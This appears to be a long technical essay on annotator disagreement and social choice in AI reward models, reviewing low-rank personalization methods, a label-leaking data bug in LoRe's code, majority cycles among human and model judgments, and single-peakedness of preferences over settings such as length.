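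Suppose annotators disagree about length, headings and warnings. If the people who like long responses also like headings and warnings, a single preference for thoroughness predicts their choices on all three. If the three preferences are unrelated, we need three dimensions. The table of causes could be identical in both cases. A single cause, such as length, could also involve several dimensions, because someone who wants long explanations of physics may want short advice about necklaces.

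Some causes of disagreement may not add a dimension. For example, how someone interprets the request to play a database server may not predict any of their other choices. It would then add variation that no small set of dimensions can explain. Noise can have the same effect, as with votes within parties in Congress, so we also need to know how consistently each person answers the same question.

Ali and colleagues' results hint that the disagreement has more than one dimension. Gender predicted ratings of toxicity and stereotyping, politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness, and age predicted only helpfulness ratings. If all five ratings reflected one underlying difference between people, we would expect the same traits to predict all of them. This evidence is weak because an effect that is statistically significant on one scale but not another may be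 about the same size on both.

To find out which causes of disagreement go together, we need many judgments from each person on different kinds of prompts. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five responses each. The raters in PluriHarms and in the 350-conversation part of DICES judged every item, but only for safety or harm. Larger datasets such as Community Alignment allow a more direct test, as do latent-factor models, which estimate shared components of preference from many people's choices.

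## How many dimensions are needed to predict who prefers which response?

Trying to predict people's choices might tell us how many dimensions their disagreement has, which counting its causes doesn't. Suppose a table has a row for every person, a column for every response, and a score in every cell. If people differed in only two or three ways, we could rebuild the whole table from two or three numbers per person and per response. The smallest count that works is called the table's rank, and a low-rank reward model assumes that it is small. Such a model represents chatbot responses roughly the way NOMINATE represents roll-call votes.

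### Shared components and personal weights

A reward model starts by converting a prompt and a response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text. An ordinary reward model then multiplies those numbers by one set of weights to get one score for everybody. A low-rank reward model computes several scores for each response, and each person has their own weights for adding them up. Person $u$'s overall score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

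$$s_u(x,y) = e(x,y)\cdot V w_u$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the embedding, $V$ is a matrix whose $K$ columns are the shared components, and $w_u$ is the list of the person's $K$ weights. The probability that the person prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[s_u(x,y')-s_u(x,y)]}$$

Suppose there are two components, detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, while response B scores 0.5 on detail and 1 on warmth. Ann's weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so her weighted total is 2 for A and 1 for B, which gives a 73% probability that she prefers A. Bob's weights are −0.5 for detail and 1 for warmth, so his total is −1 for A and 0.75 for B, and the probability that he prefers A is 15%.

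The program learns the components from the recorded choices, adjusting $V$ and everyone's weights to make those choices as probable as it can. If $V$ is already known, finding one person's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with $K$ unknowns, so developers hope to learn a new user's tastes from a handful of choices. Sharing the components also greatly reduces the data needed, because there are fewer numbers to estimate. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, separate scoring rules for 200 people would need 819,200 weights, while eight shared components and eight weights per person need 34,368.

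$K$ can be larger than the number of dimensions of disagreement, because one component may capture something everybody likes, such as accuracy, which helps predict choices but doesn't divide people. The number of dimensions of disagreement also depends on whether weights can be negative. With only one component, everyone ranks the responses in the same order if all weights are positive, but people can have opposite rankings if some weights are negative.

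We also can't tell from the fit what the dimensions are. We could replace detail and warmth with "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", change everybody's weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions. A good fit with two components therefore shows that two dimensions are enough, but not that people disagree about detail and warmth in particular.

### What LoRe and PReF claimed

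In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported that a low-rank model predicted choices much better than a single score for everybody. They chose $K$ by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out choices (ones they had not used for fitting), but did not report the values they chose. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Test | Who made the choices | One score for everybody | LoRe |
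|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 2,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per person | 40 annotators | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per person | 40 annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 1,286 participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

Each PersonalLLM user in the first row is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so ten components are enough by construction. The row therefore provides no evidence about how people differ.

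The Reddit choices came from real people, but LoRe's lead fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 when both models had more data. If the lead came entirely from differences between annotators, more data should have made those differences easier to detect. Part of the lead may instead have come from LoRe learning the annotators' shared taste more efficiently.

The most impressive result was on PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 live conversations in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues fitted the components to half of the participants they kept, then learned each remaining person's weights from fewer than four choices on average. LoRe correctly predicted which response a person preferred 71% of the time in both groups.

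A similar method, PReF, comes closer to showing how many components are needed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) used six components for PRISM and eight for Attributes, a dataset created for the paper. On PRISM, using more than six brought little improvement with 40 choices from each user.

However, a language model made the choices in both datasets. PReF needs different people to judge the same responses, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely did. Shenfeld and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a participant's profile, which included age, religion, values and stated preferences, and asked which of two responses that person would prefer. They did this with 50 profiles for each pair of responses. Six components were therefore needed to predict GPT-4o's guesses about people. Those guesses could easily have fewer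 dimensions than real preferences, because GPT-4o may rely on the same few traits every time.

The Attributes dataset is even further from real disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal, and had GPT-4o simulate 84 users who each preferred two of the traits. All the differences between users came from those seven pairs, so it is unsurprising that eight components worked well.

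Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of responses so that PReF could learn their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each with one response from GPT-4o and a version revised to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

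This is encouraging for personalization, but it doesn't show that the volunteers had different tastes. If most people prefer engaging answers, a revision that makes answers more engaging would often win even if everyone received the same revision. To rule this out, the researchers could have shown volunteers some responses revised to suit someone else.

### Removing the personal weights

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, made a comparison of this kind using choices by real people. They write each person's weights as a sum,

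$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the same for everybody and $\delta_u$ is how far this person departs from it. After fitting the model, they set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measured how well the shared part alone predicted held-out choices. If the model had learned how people really differ, removing the personal terms should make it less accurate.

They used PRISM and a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected partly for research on personalization (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator picks the best of four responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

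Eldagla and colleagues studied 200 Community Alignment annotators who worked in English and had at least 50 usable pairs of responses. The median annotator had 225 pairs, but this overstates how much information each person gave, because picking one response out of four yields three pairs. An existing reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices, and the new model predicted 67%. Setting $K$ to 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 made no real difference.

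All of the improvement came from the shared part. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, a drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on large values had restrained the personal terms too much, but removing it made no difference. Looking only at the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't help either.

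They also fitted the shared components to 140 people and then tried to learn personal weights on those components for 60 others. Using these weights made the predictions slightly worse.

| Pairs from each new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

On both datasets, a scoring rule fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a rule fitted to a randomly chosen stranger. In this test, zero dimensions were needed to predict who prefers which response, because one scoring rule for what people generally like was enough, and adding information about who was choosing did not improve the predictions.

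This result is stronger than we would expect from political opinion. Ideology explained 14% of the variation in Americans' policy opinions. If one dimension explained as much of the variation in choices between responses, knowing each person's position on it would have raised accuracy from 67% to about 72%, assuming that tastes and errors follow bell curves. The real gain would be smaller because the model would have to estimate those positions from limited data, but the test could have detected a gain of even one percentage point.

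The result is also surprising because length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and Wang's study of divergent annotations. Community Alignment annotators chose the longer response 50.8% of the time overall. If the split is nearly even because some annotators prefer long responses and others prefer short ones, personal weights should have helped, provided that the embedding encodes length.

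### Could the method have missed real differences?

A model can also miss differences that exist, so Eldagla and colleagues first tested theirs on 60 simulated people, built to differ in which qualities they liked and disliked. All 60 judged the same responses. A single shared rule predicted 52% of the held-out choices, barely better than chance, while personal rules predicted 91%. On average, a simulated person's own rule predicted their choices better than another simulated person's rule did by 40 percentage points, compared with roughly zero for the real people.

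They then planted a disagreement in the real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the embedding, removed any existing preference along it, and split the participants into two camps with opposite preferences along it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 pairs per person. So too little data per person can't fully explain why personal weights failed on PRISM, at least if the real differences were as large and simple as the planted ones.

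But the planted differences were large and simple. The PRISM signal was half the size of the typical difference between two responses, and it split everyone into two exactly opposed camps. The simulated people were also easier to model than their ten underlying qualities suggest, because a single component with positive and negative weights predicted 89% of their choices. Even so, the method matched only about half of the simulated people to their own tastes rather than someone else's.

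Eldagla and colleagues also planted preferences directly in the embedding in both tests, so the results can't show whether the embedding records the qualities that real people disagree about. The embedding came from a reward model trained to predict which response is better in general, and such a model might discard a difference that matters a lot to some users but not at all to most. They acknowledge that they may have missed weaker preferences or preferences encoded in some other way, and that they tested only two datasets and one embedding.

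Any low-rank model would miss some stable preferences, just as ideology doesn't predict some political opinions that people hold consistently. For example, someone may want blunt answers about medicine, gentle answers about careers and no jokes about religion. If these tastes don't go together in other people, a few shared components can't represent them, and a person's choices on one subject won't help predict their choices on another. Such disagreement would have very many dimensions, but this test couldn't distinguish it from no disagreement.

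Noise may account for much of the rest. The ten people who judged the same pairs twice gave the same answer 68% of the time. If that is because they misreport fixed preferences 20% of the time, a perfect model of each person would be right 80% of the time. But they would be just as consistent if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the others, and then a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. If Community Alignment annotators are like those ten people, a shared rule that is right 67% of the time could be 13 percentage points below the best possible accuracy, or only 1.

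### A formatting bug

Eldagla and colleagues also ran LoRe's released code on the same data as their own method. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted choices about three points worse than the existing reward model. With more components (higher $K$), it correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so the additional components mostly fit noise.

Eldagla and colleagues attribute LoRe's better published figures to an error in how its code prepared the data. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected ones, so the model could tell the two apart by punctuation. When they formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They say the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence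 that the bug had affected the published figures.

It is hard to tell how much of the published PRISM result the punctuation clue explains. The clue works equally well for everyone, which fits LoRe's identical accuracy for new and familiar people. But the published accuracy was 71%, not 98%. The model with a single score for everybody reached only 62.5%, though it should have been able to use the same clue. The code that produced the published figures may have differed from the released version.

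Eldagla and colleagues did not retest the Reddit summaries, so those results are still some evidence that personal weights can help predict real people's choices, at least when a few annotators judge thousands of pairs on one narrow task. PAL, a different personalization method, also beat the single score on the Reddit summaries, by 4.5 points with 100 choices per person and by 0.4 points with 150.

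### Nobody can choose a response that isn't there

Models may fail to learn people's differences because people never had a chance to express them. If an annotator wants advice that draws on religious faith and all four responses are secular, their choice can reflect only smaller differences, such as tone. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with preference data, because language models tend to give similar answers.

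The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to their mother, and picked the best of four responses. One response was a Llama model's default answer. Of the other three, the researchers selected two to express opposite values and one to strike a balance. Most of the requests tested one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression.

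Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for the balanced response, and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The averages formed a single hump near the middle in every country, but many people were clearly to one side or the other on both dimensions. Almost all the answers that 21 language models gave to the same requests in English were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores in the range the models covered.

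When a model wrote four responses to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values".

They then tested whether this variety affects what a model can learn. For prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o consistently choose whichever response better expressed a particular value, such as tradition. Models trained on its choices between PRISM's original responses hardly moved toward the value. When the choices were between the more varied responses, the trained models expressed the value better than the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o followed the same rule both times, so the lack of variety in the original responses must have caused most of the failure.

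This is a good explanation for why personal weights didn't help on PRISM. It is much less convincing for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues applied their remedy there by asking for varied answers to produce three of the four responses in the first turn of every conversation. The remedy is incomplete, since about 40% of the varied sets for the survey's requests still had no traditional response. But if people had strong and consistent differences on these dimensions, the personal weights should have picked up at least some of them.

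The survey is also weaker evidence of lasting differences between people than it seems. If the two dimensions were equally common, each person answered about seven requests on each, or fewer after Zhang and colleagues dropped cases where people had picked the default answer. If everyone had chosen at random among the other three responses, their average scores would still peak in the middle, and with seven choices each, a quarter of people would score below 0.3 or above 0.7. To separate taste from chance, we would need to know whether people who chose traditional responses to some requests also chose them for others.

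The comparison between countries is another reason for doubt. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are famous for separating countries, but Zhang and colleagues found that the dimensions explained little of the difference between countries in this survey. If people had chosen responses according to the values they express in the World Values Survey, we would expect the five countries to differ more. Perhaps people want different things from a chatbot than from their society, or perhaps many paid little attention to the values in the responses.

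Even if the spread is real, a hump in the middle doesn't show that individuals have single-peaked preferences. It shows how people's averages are distributed, not how each person ranks the responses. Someone whose average is in the middle may have chosen responses at both extremes, just as someone classed as a political moderate may hold extreme views on both sides.

### A few components do not give people a peak

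Even if later work finds personal weights that do predict real choices, and one or two components are enough, we couldn't conclude that people's preferences are single-peaked, because a low-rank reward model contains no favorite points. In a linear model with one component, such as caution, a person's score for a response is their weight times the amount of caution in it. Someone with a positive weight always prefers more caution and someone with a negative weight always prefers less, so the model can't represent a person who likes a medium amount best.

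With two components, the model can represent a favorite in the middle if the responses lie on a suitable curve. Let $t$ be a response's level of caution, and suppose that its two components are $t$ and $-t^2$. A person's score is then

$$w_1 t - w_2 t^2 = -w_2\left(t - \frac{w_1}{2w_2}\right)^2 + \frac{w_1^2}{4w_2}.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the person's ranking. If $w_2$ is positive, the score falls with the squared distance from $w_1/(2w_2)$, which is the person's ideal point, so their preferences are single-peaked in $t$. If $w_2$ is negative, $w_1/(2w_2)$ is the level of caution they like least, and their score rises in both directions away from it.

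The table applies this to the three caution settings, with $t$ equal to 0 for L, 1 for M and 2 for H.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Score for L | Score for M | Score for H | Shape | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Peak at 0 | L, M, H |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Peak at 1.25 | M, H, L |
| −1.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Valley at 0.75 | H, L, M |

These are the three rankings that produced a majority cycle at the start. Two shared components reproduce all of them perfectly, even though the responses differ only in caution. A low-dimensional model can therefore fit perfectly even when a median rule isn't guaranteed to work. To learn whether everyone has a peak, we would have to check the sign of each person's $w_2$.

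Differences in quality can also hide a peak. If the response at the medium setting is badly written and everyone scores it 2 points lower, the person in the second row scores L, M and H at 0, −0.5 and 1. They then rank the settings H, L, M, even though their preferred level of caution is still 1.25.

Ideal-point models assume that each person's preferences have a peak. In one version of PAL, as Bose and colleagues describe it, each person has a point in a learned space, and a response's score depends on its squared distance from that point. Preferences still need not be single-peaked along one shared axis, because the space can have hundreds of dimensions, and two are enough for a majority cycle. In PAL's other version, which Bose and colleagues show is a special case of their own model, the score is linear in the person's weights. So a paper may describe users by their ideal points even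 when the model it uses has no peaks.

Linear models have done better than PAL in direct comparisons, but this isn't good evidence against peaks. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted new people's preferences correctly 71% of the time and PAL 59%, but the formatting bug may have affected those figures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with PAL on their Attributes dataset, using 20 answers from each simulated user. The users preferred PReF's responses to the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 61% for PAL's. But every trait in that dataset is a preference for one extreme, such as verbose over concise. No simulated user preferred a medium-length answer, for example, so the comparison didn't test whether PAL can model peaks.

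## Do majorities cycle when people compare AI responses?

To find out whether majorities cycle, we need to know which response the majority prefers in every pair, then check whether those preferences contain a cycle. Counting dimensions or testing for single-peakedness isn't enough, because a low-rank reward model can reproduce a majority cycle perfectly, and rankings that are far from single-peaked may produce no cycle.

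Scores always form a ranking, so a reward model cannot agree with every majority if the majorities cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no cycles and no pair is exactly tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority. They also show that it is enough to check groups of three responses, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D do.

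### What random rankings would produce

In the usual benchmark, each voter ranks the options independently and at random. Three voters can rank three options in 216 equally likely ways (6 × 6 × 6). A cycle requires one voter for each of the rankings L M H, M H L and H L M, or one for each of their reversals. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle.

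With a very large number of voters, the probability rises to

$$\frac14-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx 8.8\%.$$

The 1/4 would be the chance of a cycle if the three majorities were independent coin flips, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. The second term accounts for the consistency of each person's ranking. Someone who prefers L to M and M to H must also prefer L to H, which makes a cycle among the majorities less likely.

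A cycle somewhere becomes more likely as the number of options grows. Suppose three people rank 30 responses at random, and we divide the responses into ten separate groups of three. Each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so all ten avoid one with probability $(17/18)^{10}$, or 56%. There is therefore at least a 43% chance of a cycle. Liu and colleagues use this argument to show that the chance of no cycle among $n$ responses is at most

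$$\left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}.$$

The true chance of a cycle is much higher, because 30 responses contain 4,060 groups of three and the argument covers only ten of them.

Liu and colleagues then extend the result to rankings that are not completely random. In the Luce model, each response has a weight, and people are more likely to put responses with larger weights near the top. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences.

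The cycles in the Luce model come from asking too few people, so that conclusion is too strong. If two responses have weights of 3 and 2, a random person prefers the first with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Standard reward models assume this formula. Across the whole population, the majority therefore prefers the response with the larger weight, so its preferences can't cycle. A cycle appears only when a small group happens to produce a majority that the population doesn't share. The theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows, so it describes the judgments of a small panel rather than the public's preferences. The number of responses may also need to be very large. With three annotators and weights that differ by at most a factor of two, the proof guarantees an even chance of a cycle only at nearly 29,000 responses, although the real chance is higher.

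People also agree about some things, which random rankings don't reflect. Suppose 1,000 people rank three responses, and 100 of them share the ranking A, B, C while the other 900 rank at random. This slight agreement gives A about 55% of the vote against C and cuts the chance of a cycle from almost 9% to less than 0.1%. But the chance can also be higher than 8.8%, and a cycle is certain if people's rankings follow the pattern in the example of the three caution settings.

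### Cycles that leave a clear winner

Many cycles don't affect which response is best. In an example from Liu and colleagues, response 1 beats response 2 with 51%, response 2 beats response 3 with 51%, and response 3 beats response 1 with 54%. But response 4 beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51%, so it is the Condorcet winner and the cycle only leaves second place unclear.

If no pair is tied, responses divide into tiers like this. Each tier is either a single response or a group that forms a cycle, and every response beats all those in lower tiers. There is a Condorcet winner unless the top tier is a cycle.

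If a large group ranked the options at random, there would be a Condorcet winner 91% of the time with three options, 82% with four and 39% with 15. Liu and colleagues show that with three annotators the probability eventually falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of options, and with many annotators almost in proportion to $1/n$. Language models can write any number of responses to a prompt, but this may not make a winner very unlikely, because many of the responses would be near copies of each other and people would not rank those independently.

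### Real elections usually have a winner

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* found that most elections in its collection had a Condorcet winner, which agrees with earlier studies of other elections. With 15 candidates in each test election, random rankings would produce a Condorcet winner at most about 39% of the time. But most of the "voters" in this collection are not people, and many of their rankings are almost identical, which makes cycles unlikely.

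Human electorates do sometimes produce cycles. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who reported one among Danish voters.

Majorities can't cycle if more than two-thirds of people agree on every pair of responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of these three majorities, so the three percentages add up to at most 200%, and at least one of them must be two-thirds or less.

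This is a reason to be cautious about applying the election results to AI. Annotators in MultiPref agreed with each other only weakly, so many of the majorities are probably well below two-thirds. Narrow majorities can cycle, though they don't have to.

### Why annotation data rarely reveal cycles

Liu and colleagues and the other theoretical work on cycles in reward training don't count cycles in real human comparisons. Neither do the studies of MultiPref, PRISM and Community Alignment discussed earlier, so we can't tell from any of this work how often majorities cycle over AI responses.

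The way developers collect the data makes cycles hard to count. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person rated each response and there is no majority to examine. In datasets of pairwise comparisons, such as MultiPref, a cycle can show up only if annotators compared every pair among the same three responses.

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because the prompts differ, these votes could show cycles among models but not among responses to the same prompt. A cycle among models could occur even if everyone agreed about every response. Suppose everyone ranks three models, from best to worst, A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for essays and C, A, B for mathematics. If the three types of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts.

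Community Alignment looks more promising because many of its prompts have at least ten annotators. But each annotator only picked the best of four responses, so we don't know how they rank the other three.

If we count only the preferences we know, A beats B whenever more people picked A than picked B. This ranks the responses by number of picks, so it can never produce a cycle, whatever people really prefer. In the cycle over caution settings, L has the most first choices, so this count would show L beating both of the others, although a majority prefers H to L.

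Researchers would need many people to each rank all of the same responses to count cycles properly. The closest existing data may be PluriHarms and the 350-conversation part of DICES, where about 100 people judged every item. Researchers could check both for cycles now, but the results would be about which requests or conversations people consider more harmful, not which of several responses they prefer.

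### How small samples create false cycles

A cycle among a handful of annotators is weak evidence that the public's preferences cycle. If people are evenly split on all three pairs of responses and different annotators judge each pair, each majority is random and the three form a cycle 25% of the time. The rate is only 5.6% to 8.8% when each annotator ranks all three responses at random, because an individual ranking can't contain a cycle.

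False cycles are also common when people are not evenly split. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer A to C, so there is no real cycle. The table shows how often a cycle would still appear in the data if different annotators judged each pair. The last column shows how often one would appear for the real cycle over caution settings, where the majorities are 67%, 68% and 65%.

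| Annotators per pair | Cycle appears, none is real | Cycle appears, one is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 33% |
| 5 | 19% | 50% |
| 25 | 7% | 88% |
| 101 | 0.1% | over 99% |

With one annotator per pair, the data look similar whether or not the cycle is real. Even 25 annotators per pair are too few for a search through many prompts. If a researcher checked 1,000 groups of three responses like the first one, about 65 would appear to cycle.

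Careless answers make false cycles more likely by bringing majorities closer to 50%. If annotators misreport their preference 20% of the time, a 60% majority shrinks to 56% and a 65% majority to 59%. These errors don't reverse any majority in a very large sample, so they can't create a cycle there, but ruling out a cycle requires more annotators.

A raw count of cycles would therefore be hard to interpret. Researchers would need to compare it with the number expected if the public had a single majority ranking and the annotators were a random sample.

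### Training on one person's choice

Standard training can go against the majority even when there is no cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank A over B over C, and three rank C over A over B. C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B by 5 to 0, so A gets seven votes across its two comparisons, while C gets six. Standard training in effect adds up these votes, so it gives A the highest score.

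Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that training works well in practice despite failures like this because developers usually pay for only one judgment of each pair. If each pair has exactly one judgment, a response either wins or loses each comparison outright, and the standard fit ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. In the example, suppose the annotator assigned to each pair shares the majority's view. C then wins two comparisons, A wins one and B wins none, so C gets the highest score.

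Xiao and colleagues prove that this works in general. Training gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others in the recorded choices. It reproduces the whole ranking if the choices contain no cycle, and it gives three responses the same score if they form a cycle.

Each "majority" in the proof is a single person's choice, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. In the example where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer A to C, A is the public's Condorcet winner. With one randomly chosen annotator per pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 39% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 24% of the time and C 14%. In the remaining 23% of cases, the recorded choices form a cycle. Training will follow the recorded choices, which often differ from what most people want. Real reward models learn from many prompts at once, which may average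 out some of these errors, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

The evidence that training data meet the condition comes from how developers collect labels. Xiao and colleagues argue that a second annotator would double the cost, and quote a 2022 description of OpenAI's method, in which annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. But an annotator who ranks all the responses can't produce a cycle, and the "Condorcet winner" is then that person's favorite. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 don't meet the condition, because several people judge each response. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities largely incidental and attribute it to limited budgets.

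When several annotators judge each pair, one recommendation is to replace their votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Some developers already do this. The fit then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, so it always finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% majority, and with only a few annotators per pair, many of the narrow majorities will be wrong.

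### Inconsistent choices by language models

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses, and these judges can also have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which such cycles made the ranking of models depend on which model was the baseline. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A looks better than C when we compare both with B, but C wins when we compare the two directly.

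Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to repeatedly choose between pairs of items. In four tasks, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger American city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

The test covers more than cycles. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C. If one ranking with random errors explains its choices, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60% fails the test, although its preferences don't cycle. In nearly all cases, the researchers found more failures than random error could explain, and the excess remained when they held the instructions and the order of the options fixed.

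Some of the failures are real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, much as different voters hold different ones. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. On moral questions, the separate rankings may reflect different values, but on factual questions they look more like confusion, so cycles can arise even when a question doesn't involve values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, sometimes ranked Denver as the third-largest city on the list and sometimes as the 41st.

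They also applied the statistical model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving car accidents. They found three rankings, accounting for 59%, 26% and 15% of the answers. The first tends to favor children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors, executives and other people of high status. If people followed these rankings without error, the 59% would decide every pairwise vote and majorities could not cycle. Real answers contain errors, so this doesn't prove there are no cycles, but a split into three rankings is not enough to produce one.

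### Cycles among benchmark scores

Majority cycles also appear when the "voters" are measures of performance. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used results from HELM, which records several measurements for each language model it tests. They ranked 23 models by each measurement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The cycle for formal logic, one of those subjects, looks like this.

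| Rank | Accuracy | Speed | Shortest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measurements, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measurements and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

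Cycles had many chances to appear, because there are 1,771 ways to choose three models from 23. If three measurements had ranked the models at random, we would expect about 98 cycles in each subject, and practically every subject would have had at least one. Six subjects had none, which suggests that the measurements are more orderly than random rankings. The researchers also tested 3,486 combinations of models and measurements for single-peakedness. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, which rules out cycles for those combinations.

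## Do settings such as caution or length give each person a single favorite level?

Rankings alone can't show which axis people have in mind, but a numerical setting has a built-in one. Answers of 50, 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 words, for example, can be ordered by length before anyone states a preference. People's preferences along that axis still may not have a single peak, because people can prefer both ends of a scale to its middle, as some did in Egan's surveys on public policy.

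Almost everyone will have a favorite level of any setting, but their preferences are single-peaked only if they like levels less the further they are from that favorite in either direction. A test would need each person to rank at least three levels for the same request, with the answers' other qualities held fixed, since a badly written middle answer could hide a peak. Any ranking of two levels is single-peaked, and a random ranking of three often is too, so five levels would make a much better test than three.

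Researchers should also ask each person more than once. Suppose someone always prefers shorter answers but picks the wrong one in 20% of comparisons. That error rate would explain how often the ten people who judged the same pairs twice changed their answers. With these errors, the medium answer loses to the short one 80% of the time and to the long one 20% of the time, so it loses to both 16% of the time. If everyone were like this, about one person in six would seem to have a valley, although nobody does.

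None of the user studies described below meets all of these conditions. In most of them, different people saw different levels, or each person saw different levels on different requests.

### Sliders record a favorite and nothing else

Product controls look like a promising source of data. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), 11 of 12 participants preferred sliders for qualities that vary by degree, such as tone, formality, warmth and humor. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) gave people a slider to choose among five versions of each answer, each at a different level of complexity.

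But a slider shows only the level a person chooses. If someone settles on level 4, we don't know whether they like level 1 better than level 3. They may not know either, unless they have read all five versions. A simple test would be to remove the level they chose and ask them to choose again. Someone with single-peaked preferences would move from 4 to 3 or 5, so a move to 1 would show that their preferences aren't single-peaked.

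Other experiments test whether people benefit from being able to adjust an AI's answers. In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people asked Google's Gemini about four health topics. Some couldn't adjust the answers, some could choose to make them shorter or longer, and others were required to do so. This design measures the effect of customization rather than which lengths people like.

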